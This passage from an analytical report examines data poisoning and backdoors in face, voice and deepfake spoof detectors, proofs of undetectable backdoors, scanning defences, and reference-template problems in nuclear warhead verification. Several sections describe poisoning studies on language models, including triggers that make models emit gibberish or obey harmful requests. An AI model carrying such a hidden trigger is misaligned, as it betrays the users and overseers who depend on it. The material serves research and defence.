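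Despite these weaknesses, the experiments show a large difference between careless and carefully designed poison. At the same stated rate, random label flipping barely changed the detector's answers, while SyntheticPop made it accept nearly every recording. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence comes from one weak detector and one dataset. The result for plain synthetic speech may matter more in practice, because it suggests that such speech can make a detector worse if it enters the training data, which could happen by accident. However, Jamdar and Belman tested only a large amount of it.

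Kamel and colleagues find that most other audio attacks of this kind need either an unrealistically large share of the training data or white-box access. One attack on speech models, for instance, had to poison at least 10% of the training data. A detector that misses 96% of spoofs would also fail any fair test before a bank began to use it. An adversary can avoid this by planting a backdoor, which leaves ordinary test results almost unchanged.

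### How poison reaches the training data

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers edit their own training sets, so the results show what an adversary could do with access to the data but not how the adversary would get it. In practice, an adversary can poison training data through public data, suppliers, labelling or retraining on inputs from daily use.

Attackers can most easily poison training data through public sources. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* observes that an attacker can rarely edit an existing training database but can often supply new material for it. Security companies collect malware from web repositories and honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attacks), so malware authors can choose some of the examples that the companies' detectors learn from. Developers of voice systems also take recordings from the web, where a forger can post their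 own.

A supplier can corrupt data before the developer sees it. Jamdar and Belman list three possible sources of poisoned data: malicious data providers, outside contributors to open speech collections, and compromised software that prepares recordings for training. Their experiments don't use any of these sources.

An adversary can poison training data by changing its labels, even when every recording is authentic. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) considers a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. The attacker might be an insider or someone who has compromised the company that labels the recordings. They change only the label, from "truck" to "car", in 0.5% to 2% of the training records, so a developer who checked only the audio files would find nothing wrong. The attack works on any file or program in the training process that lacks a digital signature, including the list that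 divides the data into training and test sets.

An adversary can also stage false events for a working sensor to record. Park and colleagues give the example of fake satellite-navigation signals, which cause a receiver to record the wrong position. Encrypting and authenticating the data doesn't help, because the sensor accurately records what it received. Kimpson's corrupted GPU recordings demonstrate this kind of attack, since the operator never has to alter a file.

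Retraining a system on the inputs it receives in use lets anyone who uses it contribute training examples. SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from the mail its users receive. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made it useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages. The Kearns and Li limit for 1% control is an error of about 1%, so nearly all of the damage came from how this particular filter learned.

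For some systems, poisoning may be easier than evasion. On its site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky rates poisoning as far more dangerous than evasion for its own spam-detection model. The model is one component of a larger system, so outsiders can't submit messages to it directly and study its outputs, but they can send mail that may end up in its training data.

The documented incidents also involve services that keep learning from what outsiders send. They include the campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and the ransomware samples on VirusTotal that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that the poisoning his team sees most often is "model skewing", an attempt to shift the boundary between what a classifier treats as good and bad. His report is evidence that attackers try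 this regularly, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

The evidence about face and voice detectors is weaker. The voice frauds that Kamel and colleagues describe did not depend on corrupted training data. A fraudster who can already fool people with a cloned voice has little need to poison a detector. That could change if detectors improve, especially if banks retrain them on recordings of customers' calls.

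## Backdoors that leave the test score intact

A backdoored detector can pass an ordinary test because it errs only on inputs that carry the trigger.

### How a detector learns an extra rule

Suppose the border gate's software also looks for red-framed glasses, and sets g to 1 if the face has them and to 0 if not. The gate rejects a picture if

shine + flatness − w × g > 8,

where w is a weight that the training algorithm chooses. Nobody in the honest training data wears such glasses, so w stays at 0. The gang then adds photographs of people in red-framed glasses, with totals for shine and flatness of 12 to 14, under the label "genuine". The training algorithm could fit these examples by raising the boundary from 8 to 14, but the detector would then accept all the photographs labelled "spoof" as well. Setting w to 7 costs nothing, because no other picture has g = 1. A photograph with a total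 of 14 now passes if the person in it wears red-framed glasses, since 14 − 7 = 7. For every face without them, the detector answers exactly as before.

A deep network finds features such as glasses in the pixels, so it doesn't need a separate entry for them. *DeBackdoor* (2025) traces the method to an attack called BadNets, which stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to the class the attacker wanted. The network learned the patch as a strong feature of that class.

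Much simpler classifiers learn triggers too. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates of 97% to 100% on small pictures of digits and clothing. Accuracy on clean digits never changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. The largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points, for a linear SVM at a poisoning rate of 20%.

An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the extra rule. Only a spoof with the trigger can expose it, because the detector is right to accept live travellers in red-framed glasses. If one spoof in 10,000 has the trigger, a test with 1,000 spoofs has about a 90% chance of containing no such spoofs. Even if it contains one, the measured missed-spoof rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

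### Changed labels and clean labels

In this example, the gang puts the trigger on spoofs and labels them "genuine". Anyone who looked through the faces labeled "genuine" might notice that some were photographs. In a clean-label attack, the gang puts the trigger only on live faces, for which "genuine" is the correct label.

Clean-label attacks are harder. A live face with a total of 4 passes the gate even when w is 0, so the training algorithm has no error to correct and doesn't learn to use the glasses. The attacker has to make the other evidence less useful. *Where the Devil Hides* (Yuan, Dong and Li, 2025) did this with a faint trigger designed to make real faces look fake to an existing deepfake detector. A new detector trained on these faces could match the label "real" only by relying on the trigger. In tests on four networks, this step raised the attack success rate from 84–87% to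 96–98%.

### A backdoor for one photograph

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, attacked the kind of detector that a border gate uses. They chose one spoof, a recording of a face shown on a screen, as the trigger image. They then blended its facial features into live faces from the training set, using a program designed to disguise people's identities. The altered faces look almost unchanged and still show live people, so their labels remain correct. A detector trained on them learns to associate the trigger image's features with live faces.

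The researchers used two datasets, SiW (4,778 videos of 165 people) and OULU-NPU (4,950 videos of 55 people), and two detectors, STDN and PatchNet. They compared their method of making poisoned images with an older one, TIP-IM, which leaves visible stripes. The table gives the average classification error rate (ACER) on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate for the trigger image.

| Dataset and test | Detector | Poisoning method | Live training images replaced | ACER before and after | Attack success |
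|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, trained on prints, tested on screens | STDN | Their own | 50% | 12.7%, 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, trained on prints, tested on screens | STDN | TIP-IM | 50% | 13.7%, 11.6% | 92.3% |
| SiW, new poses and expressions | PatchNet | Their own | 60% | 2.6%, 2.0% | 100% |
| SiW, new poses and expressions | PatchNet | TIP-IM | 50% | 1.9%, 2.0% | 93.9% |
| OULU-NPU, new paper and screens | PatchNet | TIP-IM | 60% | 3.5%, 8.9% | 40.0% |
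| OULU-NPU, new cameras | PatchNet | Their own | 80% | 8.4%, 8.0% | 43.3% |

The attack on PatchNet with SiW is the most convincing, because it always succeeded and the detector's ordinary error did not rise. Iwamatsu and colleagues say that ACER hardly changed in the attack on STDN either, but it rose by half in their results, from 12.7% to 19.1%. An operator who knew what to expect could notice that increase. STDN was also trained only on prints, whereas the trigger image showed a screen, so even an unpoisoned detector might have had trouble detecting it. In the test with new poses, the researchers could not raise the success rate against STDN without also raising its ordinary error.

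On OULU-NPU, the attack failed more often than it succeeded, even with 80% of the live images replaced.

The attacker in these experiments had to replace 50% to 80% of the live images, which is realistic only for someone who supplies or stores the dataset. Each attack made the detector accept only one chosen image. That might still be enough for a gang with one stolen passport, since the gang needs only the owner's photograph to be accepted. However, the researchers gave the detector an existing recording of the trigger image. The gang would have to hold the photograph up to a new camera under different lighting, and the experiments don't show whether the backdoor would still work.

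### Triggers that work on any fake face

A trigger that works on any fake is much more useful to an attacker. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, made one for deepfake detectors with a clean-label attack that altered 10% of the training videos. They tested it on three detectors. Two of these, SBI and Face X-ray, are unusually hard to poison because they train only on real faces and make their own fakes by blending pieces of those faces. If a real face carries a trigger, the blended fake carries it too, under the label "fake", so the detector doesn't learn to associate the trigger with either label.

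Liang and colleagues got around this by designing a pattern that changes as much as possible when it shifts by a few pixels. Blending shifts parts of the face, so the trigger in the blended fake no longer resembles the one in the real face.

They measured success with a version of AUROC that replaces the real faces with fakes carrying the trigger. It equals the probability that the detector rates a fake with the trigger as more genuine than a fake without it, so 50% means the trigger has no effect.

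| Detector | AUROC on ordinary faces, before and after poisoning | Effect of the trigger (50% = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 85.1%, 85.2% | 99.7% |
| SBI | 92.3%, 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Face X-ray | 78.9%, 77.7% | 79.8% |

The best older trigger had reached only 68% on SBI. These figures are not attack success rates, because a fake can score as more genuine than other fakes and still be classified as fake. But SBI's average score for fake faces fell from 56 to 16 when they carried the trigger, on a scale where 100 means certainly fake. In a separate study, 74 people noticed signs of manipulation in 37% of the faces with this trigger, compared with 50% to 88% of those with older triggers.

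Yuan and colleagues followed this work in 2025 with triggers that depend on a secret passcode and adapt to each image. They trained eight detectors on 10,000 real and 10,000 fake faces. In the clean-label version, 90% to 98% of fakes with the right passcode passed as real, compared with at most 9% of those with a wrong one. Accuracy on ordinary faces fell by at most about one percentage point. A supplier of training data could therefore sell access to the backdoor, and a defender who obtained the program that makes the triggers could not use it without the passcode.

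In their changed-label version, the researchers put the trigger on real faces and labelled them fake. The success rates of 99% to 100% therefore measure how often the detector rejected genuine faces, rather than how often it accepted fake ones.

The attacker also changed more of the data than the stated poisoning rate of 5%. To make the detector ignore wrong passcodes, Yuan and colleagues added triggers with wrong passcodes to half of the fake images and left their labels unchanged. Together with the 10% of real images that carried the right passcode, these make up about 30% of the dataset. The passcode seems to account for most of the changed images, because in a comparison with older attacks that can't use passcodes, a poisoning rate of 5% was enough for a success rate of 97%.

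Voice systems have similar weaknesses. Kamel and colleagues describe an attack that altered recordings with a voice-conversion program and succeeded 99.94% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. Another attack succeeded 98.9% of the time but required poisoning 5% to 10% of the data, and its success varied with the emotion in the speech.

### The number of poisoned examples or their share

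Collecting more honest data may not weaken a backdoor, even though it lowers the percentage of poisoned examples, which is the measure all these studies report. In the toy example, honest pictures without red-framed glasses have g = 0, so they provide no evidence about the right value of w, however many the agency collects. Only correctly labeled spoofs in red-framed glasses would contradict the gang's examples, and if the trigger is rare, the honest data may contain none. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for some simple models, whereas earlier theoretical guarantees for backdoor attacks weakened as the poisoned share fell.

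*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text of the smallest model and 0.00016% of that of the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

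Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on only clean data did weaken a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

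The number 250 applies to that attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a model that operates software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The one effect of clean data was to keep the backdoor hidden. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model also began to misbehave without the trigger. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that caused misclassification had a success rate at or near 100% on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% on one with 8 billion.

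These experiments tested language models, not spoof detectors, and none of the face studies varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately. The reasoning about rare triggers should apply to spoof detectors too, so a larger dataset isn't necessarily safer, but the threshold could be very different from 250 poisoned examples. Iwamatsu and colleagues had to replace at least half of the live images, while voice attacks have worked with 1% of the data.

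### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a customer cannot rely on testing to find a backdoor when the adversary does the training. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application, and no efficient test will reveal the backdoor to the bank.

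The first construction, which can be applied to a spoof detector, uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one.

1. The company adds a signature checker to an honest classifier.
2. For each image, the checker treats most of the pixel values as a message and the faintest digits of some pixels as a possible signature.
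3. If the signature is valid, the classifier answers "genuine". Otherwise it gives its honest answer.
4. To get a spoof accepted, the company signs the image and writes the signature into the faint digits.

A customer would have to forge a signature to find any image on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one, even after seeing many triggered images or reading the program and finding the checker. The theorem assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption.

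A customer who can inspect the classifier may still notice that it contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a second backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the complete classifier and its training data. It applies to a simple network that computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, the vectors gᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The adversary chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

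The adversary can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the program's random vectors. To detect this, the customer would have to distinguish the tampered vectors from truly random ones. This task, called *continuous learning with errors*, is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar backdoor for another simple network relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem.

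Anyone who obtains the same input with and without this second backdoor's trigger can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then use the backdoor too. The proof covers only networks whose random vectors stay fixed, but in most deep networks, training adjusts all the weights. It is an open question whether the backdoor would survive this.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

The signature construction still holds, because nobody has shown that one-way functions don't exist. The assumption about lattices looks less secure than it did in 2022. According to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography*, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a method, found by an internal Claude model, for solving the Module-LWE problem faster than experts had believed possible. Two of NIST's encryption and signature standards rest on that problem. The method needs a large quantum computer, and a group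 of cryptographers who reviewed it call it "galactic", meaning that it requires an absurd amount of computation at today's key sizes. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) also reports that the current standards hold.

Module-LWE concerns lattices with extra algebraic structure, and a method that exploits this structure may not work on the arbitrary lattices that the backdoor theorem relies on. The theorem therefore still holds against a customer with an ordinary computer. If someone found an efficient quantum method for arbitrary lattices, the theorem would no longer protect the backdoor from a customer with a quantum computer. The signature construction would still work even then, because it can use essentially any signature scheme, including ones that don't use lattices.

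### Poisoned labels cannot hide a backdoor this well

The adversary in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs either builds the classifier or controls the random numbers used in training. A gang that slips photographs into a border agency's dataset can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made with poisoned data would leave statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor planted through labels alone. The attacker labels examples according to a secret rule and relies on training to extend that rule to new inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training to get a classifier that recognises triggers just as well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's own training can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

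Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders learned the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

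The theorem helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger. A border agency has no such examples if it has never seen a photograph with red-framed glasses get through. The proof also doesn't cover clean-label attacks like those on deepfake detectors, because the training data in those attacks never include a fake face with the working trigger.

### Scanning a finished classifier

Researchers who build backdoor scanners reply that real attackers rarely use cryptography and that ordinary backdoors do leave traces. The largest test of this view was TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a classifier's parameters. It is fast and works best on small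 models, when the scanner can learn from other models known to be clean or poisoned. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computation but was probably more successful, especially on larger models.

In one round with language models, four teams' scanners separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, but every backdoor in that test worked at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same scanners on a dozen models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. In a round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference to performance. An attacker could exploit the scanners' inconsistency on less reliable backdoors, because a fraudster who can try again may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time.

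Scanners can also raise false alarms. Clean classifiers often contain "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from honest data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and a scanner can mistake these for planted triggers. The distinction may matter little for a spoof detector, since a forger can exploit a natural shortcut just as easily. But an operator who wants to know whether a supplier acted in bad faith must tell the two apart.

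There is little evidence that scanners work against attackers who adapt to them. Reese and colleagues say that the programme did only limited exploration of advanced attacks and did not cover audio or speech. *DeBackdoor* notes that triggers that change between inputs get past scanners that look for a single pattern. In Kaneko's experiments, defenders with a trigger-inversion program learned triggers made of one or two secret strings as easily as if they had known the true labels. When the trigger required ten strings to appear together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. An adversary who trains the classifier can also run any published scanner on it and adjust the backdoor until the scanner finds nothing.

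Removing a backdoor has proved no easier than finding one, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved. Liang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both tried the same four standard remedies, including retraining on clean images and deleting neurons that seem inactive. Yuan and colleagues' clean-label trigger still worked at least 84% of the time after each remedy. Strongly blurring the input nearly eliminated the trigger's effect, but blurring also removes facial detail that a detector may need.

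Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest disabling backdoors without looking for them, by adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the classifier's answers. This provably stops any trigger that is small compared with the noise. An adversary who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier useless on honest inputs. Retraining is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an adversary can rewrite any neural network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

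A developer who holds the training data has more options than a customer who receives only the finished classifier. The developer can, for example, train several classifiers on separate parts of the data and have them vote on each input, or search the data for poisoned examples. *RPP* (2026) describes a search that is guaranteed to flag a poisoned image if its trigger exceeds a calculated size. Smaller triggers can escape detection, but in the experiments they rarely produced a reliable backdoor at the same poisoning rate. The study also found that when some classes had far more examples than others, a poisoning rate of 0.3% could be enough for the attack to succeed more than 95% of the time. Spoof datasets, including the ASVspoof 2019 training set, are often unbalanced in this way.

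## When the inspected party defines what is genuine

If a gang poisons a border agency's data, the agency can still photograph some live travellers itself, but a weapons inspector can't collect her own examples of genuine warheads. Warhead designs are among a country's most closely guarded secrets, so what she knows about genuine warheads has to come, directly or indirectly, from the country she is inspecting.

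### Checking a warhead without learning how it works

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers instead of the warheads they carry. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. It never covered warheads in storage, short-range weapons or retired ones, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. A future treaty might require countries to dismantle individual warheads under inspection. The inspected country, or *host*, would then have a reason to dismantle a mock-up and hide the real warhead. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), part of the inspectors' job is to rule this out.

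An honest host also has reasons to hide what is inside. Measurements good enough to identify a warhead could reveal its shape and materials, which might help another country build one. Many proposals therefore include an *information barrier*, an automated system that analyses the secret measurements and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. Each side then worries that the other has tampered with the system, either to pass fakes or to leak secrets. Simple analogue equipment can reduce that worry, but even a perfect instrument needs a reference for its measurements.

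One option is an *attribute check*, in which the two sides agree on properties that a warhead must have. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a Russian system, designed with support from two American laboratories, that tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium's mass was more than 2 kg, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

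Under this approach, the inspected party itself declares the attributes, as *Measurement for Warhead Authentication* (2017) explains. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host also knows exactly which kinds of cheating the thresholds will miss. If a warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium, the host can hand over a lump of just over 2 kg and keep the rest. The US government has said that 4 kg is hypothetically enough for one nuclear device, so three such swaps would leave the host with enough plutonium for another weapon.

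A *template check* compares each object with a reference object, often called the "golden copy". The inspector learns only whether the two match, so nobody has to publish a threshold. The comparison usually uses the radiation that the object gives off or lets through. Sandia National Laboratories has a system that reduces this radiation measurement to 16 numbers, and a forerunner has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores at Pantex, a US weapons plant, since 1994.

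Template checks can detect fakes that would pass an attribute check. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) distinguish isotopic hoaxes, which have the right shape but cheaper material, from geometric hoaxes, which have the right material in a shape that would not work as a weapon. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested both kinds, using molybdenum and tungsten in place of two forms of plutonium. A box-shaped fake gave the same neutron reading as the genuine cylinder from the front, but the readings differed when they turned both objects by 45 or 90 degrees. Each measurement took about five minutes.

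### What happens if the template is fake

Suppose a real warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium and reads 400 on the inspector's instrument. The host has also built fakes that contain 1 kg and read 100. The instrument passes anything within 10% of the template.

| Object | Reading | Template from a real warhead (passes 360–440) | Template from a fake (passes 90–110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real warhead | 400 | Pass | Fail |
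| Fake | 100 | Fail | Pass |

If the host supplies a fake as the template, every matching fake passes and every real warhead fails. The host can hand over a thousand fakes, collect a thousand certificates and keep all its warheads. The missed-spoof rate is 100%, but the inspector sees every test pass. A more precise instrument doesn't help, because it only matches fakes to the fake template more reliably.

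Cryptography doesn't help either. A *zero-knowledge protocol* lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston's example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine of the pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, he can be fairly sure that the bags held the same number, but he still doesn't know that number, which may have been zero.

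A review panel at Sandia made the same objection to the warhead version. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues write in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that all the objects a host declares could match one another and still be equivalent to "an empty container". They saw no way to do without a reference warhead authenticated by other means.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that sends neutrons through each object onto detectors in which the host, the party being inspected, has already stored the negative of the expected image. A genuine object cancels the negative and leaves a flat picture that reveals nothing. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use with which object, so a host that has prepared special negatives for its fakes can't be sure that each fake will be paired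 with its matching negative. In tests with aluminium and steel cubes, the method distinguished altered arrangements from the reference.

Suppose the host presents n objects, of which s are fakes, and prepares s matching negatives. There are C(n,s) ways to choose s objects out of n, and only one of them pairs every fake with a fake's negative. If β is the highest chance that a mismatch passes unnoticed, then

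chance of evading detection ≤ 1/C(n,s) + β(1 − 1/C(n,s)).

Philippe and colleagues assume that the reference object is genuine, so at most n − 1 of the objects can be fakes. With ten objects, nine of them fakes, and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, and further tests lower it. If the reference is also a fake, then s = n and C(n,n) = 1. The bound is then 1 however many tests the inspector runs, because no wrong pairing is left for her to find.

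### Drawing the reference from deployed missiles

The usual remedy is to stop the host from choosing the reference. In the procedure that Engel and Danagoulian describe, inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and, together with the host, pick a weapon at random. Both sides then accompany the weapon, under tamper-proof seals, to a facility where nobody can add or remove anything while technicians take it apart. Its plutonium core becomes the reference. The inspectors trust it because a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack is unlikely to have put fakes on many of them.

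Fetter and Cochran (1991) had proposed something similar in *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information*, with a reference set of about ten warheads from several sites. They thought a host could easily mix in 10% or 20% decoys. If 20% of the warheads are decoys, the chance that ten chosen at random are all decoys is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, compared with one in five for a single warhead.

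However, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten is a fake (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and even one can badly distort the range of readings that pass. Suppose nine references read 400 and the tenth, a fake, reads 100. Their average is 370 and their standard deviation is about 95. A rule that passes anything within three standard deviations of the average would accept readings from about 85 to 655, including fakes that read 100. A more extreme fake among the references would also pass, because a single outlier among ten otherwise identical readings is always 2.85 standard deviations from the average.

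Fetter and Cochran foresaw that a host might try to make the system accept a wide range in this way. They proposed that a computer compare each reference warhead with the other nine, then each pair with the other eight, and so on, and alert the inspectors if any group stood out. In this example, the reading of 100 would stand out at once. A host could hide the trick better by spreading the variation over all ten warheads, but if the ten are drawn at random, it doesn't know which warheads to prepare.

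An honest party also has reason to want a wide range, because it reduces the chance of rejecting real warheads. Fetter and Cochran expected the two superpowers to dismantle between 10,000 and 50,000 warheads. If the test wrongly rejected 1% of real warheads, there would be hundreds of false accusations of cheating. They recommended a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which leaves a 1% to 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole campaign. Such a low rate requires a wide range, which gives inspectors more reason to keep fakes out of the reference set.

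Someone also has to guard the reference between inspections. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the host privately record a warhead's radiation as 12 numbers on a punched card. The inspection system then displays a cryptographic hash of the card, a code that doesn't reveal the numbers but would change if the host altered them. The inspector checks the card against a trusted warhead, perhaps one she has picked from a missile. At later inspections, she only has to confirm that the hash is the same. That proves the card hasn't changed since the first check, but not that the warhead used in that check was real.

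Researchers still disagree about how much confidence a random draw deserves. Vavrek and colleagues concede in a footnote that every measurement depends on the template being authentic. They consider how to establish this an open question, one that would take classified knowledge of how a country handles its weapons to answer. In slides on their critique, Marleau and colleagues (2015) suggest that inspectors might need to have some randomly chosen warheads taken apart and their explosives tested. The inspectors could then trust an unopened warhead because the host couldn't have known it would escape the test. But a host might refuse, since the test could expose the secrets the arrangement is meant to protect.

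The argument from deterrence is also weaker for weapons in storage, because a host that puts a fake on a missile gives up a usable weapon but loses very little by keeping a fake in storage. New START left out stored warheads, among others, so a more ambitious treaty would have to deal with them.

### The Chinese warhead classifier

In April 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed replacing the template with a trained neural network. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that a template warhead may leak secrets, that it works only for warheads of the same design, and that inspectors can't be sure it is genuine. Their scheme has five steps.

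1. The host declares its nuclear material.
2. Starting from this declaration, the two sides jointly simulate many real and fake objects and calculate the pattern of neutrons that each would produce.
3. They train a network to tell the real objects' patterns from the fakes', and jointly seal the finished program.
4. For each inspection, the host builds a plastic wall with a secret arrangement of holes. The inspector picks the plastic rods and the neutron detectors at random from a stock that both sides have prepared.
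5. A neutron source makes the uranium in the object undergo fission. The resulting neutrons pass through the wall to the detectors, and the sealed network classifies the pattern as real or fake.

The wall protects the design. Without it, the detectors would show the outline of a round object. The wall is 10 cm thick and rods fill 60% of its 400 holes, so the neutrons scatter and the outline disappears. Rearranging the rods changes the pattern but not the total amount of plastic, so the overall signal strength should stay about the same.

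The label "real" means an object contains enough highly enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction. One simulated warhead, based on a public model, has a 12 kg uranium core that is 96.3% uranium-235. The fakes include a version with only 49% uranium-235, a version with 4 kg missing from the core, and objects with lead in place of uranium. Lyu and colleagues deliberately label loose pieces of uranium real if their mass and enrichment match the warhead's. They reason that a network that accepts loose pieces as well as warheads can't reveal the warhead's shape.

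The network therefore tests whether an object contains enough uranium, not whether it is a warhead. The loose pieces are the kind of geometric hoax that Engel and Danagoulian designed their rotations to catch. A host could hand over 12 kg of uranium lumps and keep an intact warhead. The host would still have given up the uranium, so the check might suit a treaty that limits weapons material, but it can't support one that counts warheads.

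### Reported accuracy and untested fakes

According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, the network achieved "extremely high accuracy" after training on millions of virtual components. Lyu and colleagues don't report its accuracy, missed-spoof rate or false-alarm rate, or how many examples they used. They describe training the network until its error falls below a target, but give neither the target nor the error it reached. Their evidence consists of simulated detector images in which the fakes produce visibly fewer neutrons than the real objects. They used no physical wall, detector or uranium. They keep the details of the loose material and the additional warhead designs secret, so outsiders can't repeat the full test.

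The fakes stand out by their low neutron counts, so a host would probably try adding neutrons. Vavrek and colleagues criticise a different system, from Sandia, because nobody had shown it could resist a fake containing a suitable neutron source. Lyu and colleagues don't describe a fake with such a source either.

Here the scheme has an advantage over a template. The physics of neutrons is public, so an inspector can recalculate the simulated patterns, check their labels, and add any fakes she thinks of to the training data. She can't do any of this with a secret object that the host supplies.

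The inspector still can't check whether the host's declaration is true. Suppose the warheads contain 12 kg of uranium and the host declares 8 kg. The version with 4 kg missing, which Lyu and colleagues label fake, would then count as real, and the host could keep 4 kg from every warhead. The inspector would struggle to object that 8 kg is too little, because the amount a weapon needs depends on design details she isn't allowed to see. A false declaration thus lets the host cheat in the same way as a fake template, so Lyu and colleagues' objection to templates also applies to their own first step.

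Sealing the network stops either side from changing it after training, but it also preserves any flaws introduced earlier. A host that had planted a backdoor could use a particular arrangement of the rods in the wall as the trigger, since the host chooses the arrangement at each inspection. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 240 of the 400 holes, so an inspector who tried arrangements at random would have almost no chance of finding the one that makes the network output "real". Lyu and colleagues don't discuss poisoning. Joint training would make it harder, but clean-label attacks on deepfake detectors showed that a backdoor can be planted even when the labels are correct.

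### Sixteen rounds with the same mistake

Lyu and colleagues argue that repeating the inspection makes cheating almost impossible. They explain this with a well-known story about a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door at its far end. A man who claims to know the password enters the tunnel by the left or the right branch, out of sight of the person he wants to convince. She then calls out the branch by which he must return. If he doesn't know the password, he can obey only if he happens to have entered by that branch, so he has one chance in two. The chance that he succeeds 16 times in a row is

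(1/2)¹⁶ = 1/65,536.

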